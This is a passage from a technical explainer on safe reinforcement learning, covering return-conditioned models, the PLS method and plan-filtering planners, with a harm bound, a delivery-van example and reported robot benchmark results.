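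| Task | Cost, ordinary targets | Cost, PLS | Reward, ordinary targets | Reward, PLS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged robot in a circle (Ant-Circle) | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Drone in a circle | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Hopping robot | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Drone on a straight course | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

PLS also corrects excessive caution. The hopping robot had been using only 12% of its cost allowance, and with different targets it earned more reward while staying well within the limit.

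Both methods need someone to label the harm in the data, and PLS also needs the agent to measure it during the trials. Suppose the one recorded shortcut lacks its damage label. Forty runs then appear to combine 10 parcels with no damage, so a model asked for that result takes the shortcut once in 40 runs and does an average of 25 units of damage per run. A PLS test of 20 runs would include the shortcut about 40% of the time, but if the complaints still went to another office, the shortcut run would look harmless too.

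### A planner that filters a model's proposals

A return-conditioned model can also propose whole plans for a planner to check against its criteria. The agent carries out the first plan that passes. The training data determines how often the model proposes each plan, and the criteria can only reject plans.

This arrangement has a safety bound that holds even if the planner's world model is wrong. Let a(τ) be the probability that the filter accepts episode τ, and let q be the share of proposals it accepts. An accepted episode has probability p(τ | r) × a(τ)/q, so the expected harm is

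E[h | r, accepted] = Σ p(τ | r) a(τ) h(τ) / q ≤ E[h | r] / q ≤ E[h] / (P(r) × q).

The first inequality holds because a(τ) is at most 1 and harm is never negative. The second is the cost bound for conditioning. Neither depends on why the filter accepts or rejects a plan. A faulty filter can increase harm only by rejecting harmless plans, so that harmful plans make up a larger share of those it accepts. The bound assumes that the proposals follow the exact conditional distribution and that each plan turns out as it did in the sampled episode. Like the cost bound, it can therefore fail when outcomes depend on luck.

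In the delivery example, a strict filter that rejects any predicted damage accepts only the careful route if its model is correct. If the model wrongly predicts that the shortcut is harmless, the filter accepts 40 of the 800 runs that delivered 10 parcels, so q is 5%. One of those 40 is the shortcut, for an average damage of 25. The bound is 1.76/(0.8 × 0.05) = 44. A lenient filter that rejects only plans with more than 100 units of predicted damage behaves differently:

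| Selection rule | Damage, correct model | Damage, faulty model | Bound, faulty model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conditioning alone | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Lenient filter | 0.95 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Strict filter | 0 | 25 | 44 |
| Planner alone, preferring the faster route | 0 | 1,000 | none |

The lenient filter is never worse than conditioning here, because it rejects nothing when it overlooks the shortcut. The strict filter does less expected damage than conditioning if the chance of this error is below 2.2/25, or 8.8%, whereas for the planner alone the chance had to be below about 1 in 455. The filter can therefore use a world model too unreliable to control the van by itself.

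Designers can estimate q by counting rejections, even if they can't tell which rejections are mistakes. They could have the agent ask a person for help whenever the filter accepts less than half of the proposals. With P(r) = 0.8, this rule would keep expected harm within 2.5 times the average in the data. The lenient filter would meet this minimum, but the strict one would not. Without a minimum, a filter could reject everything except the shortcut and still satisfy the bound, which would then be 1,760.

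The filter's effect also depends on whether it checks whole plans or single actions. If it accepts 90% of the proposals at each of 20 junctions, filtering can make a particular route 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8.2, times as likely. A planner that uses divergence with w = 1 is a soft version of the same design, because multiplying the default policy by exp[−β × L(a)] has the same effect as accepting each action with that probability, if the loss is never negative.

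Filtering would have helped with three of the four harms in the earlier delivery example. The model never proposes blocking the ramp, and the filter rejects plans that involve speeding or driving through the park. Noise from running engines remains, because the drivers caused it and no criterion covers it. Its rate could even rise from 60% to 100%, if the drivers left their engines on in all of the runs without speeding, which make up about 40% of the plans.

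A filter also can't supply a safe plan that the model doesn't generate. In *ASAP*, Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that generates a batch of plans and picks the safest. They imposed constraints absent from the training data and measured how far the chosen plan crossed the limit, with 0 meaning no violation. The average violation was 0.15 in a maze with two new obstacles and 0.25 for a simulated robot arm with tighter joint limits. For a real robot that had to move an ice cream around a juicer, it was 0.28, compared with 0.35 without selection. A simulated hopping robot had no violations. Huang and colleagues attribute the violations to a shortage of safe plans in the learned distribution.

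Their model did not condition on a return. Picking the safest plan in a batch always produces a plan, even if all of them are unsafe. In that case, a filter with a fixed standard would reject them all, leaving the robot safe but unable to do its task. Huang and colleagues' own method instead changes a generated plan just enough to satisfy the constraint, and it produced no violations in any of their tests. However, the changed plan may be one that no person would have followed, and then the bound on unlisted harms no longer applies. For example, an arm that swerves to miss the juicer could hit a cup that nobody included in the constraints.
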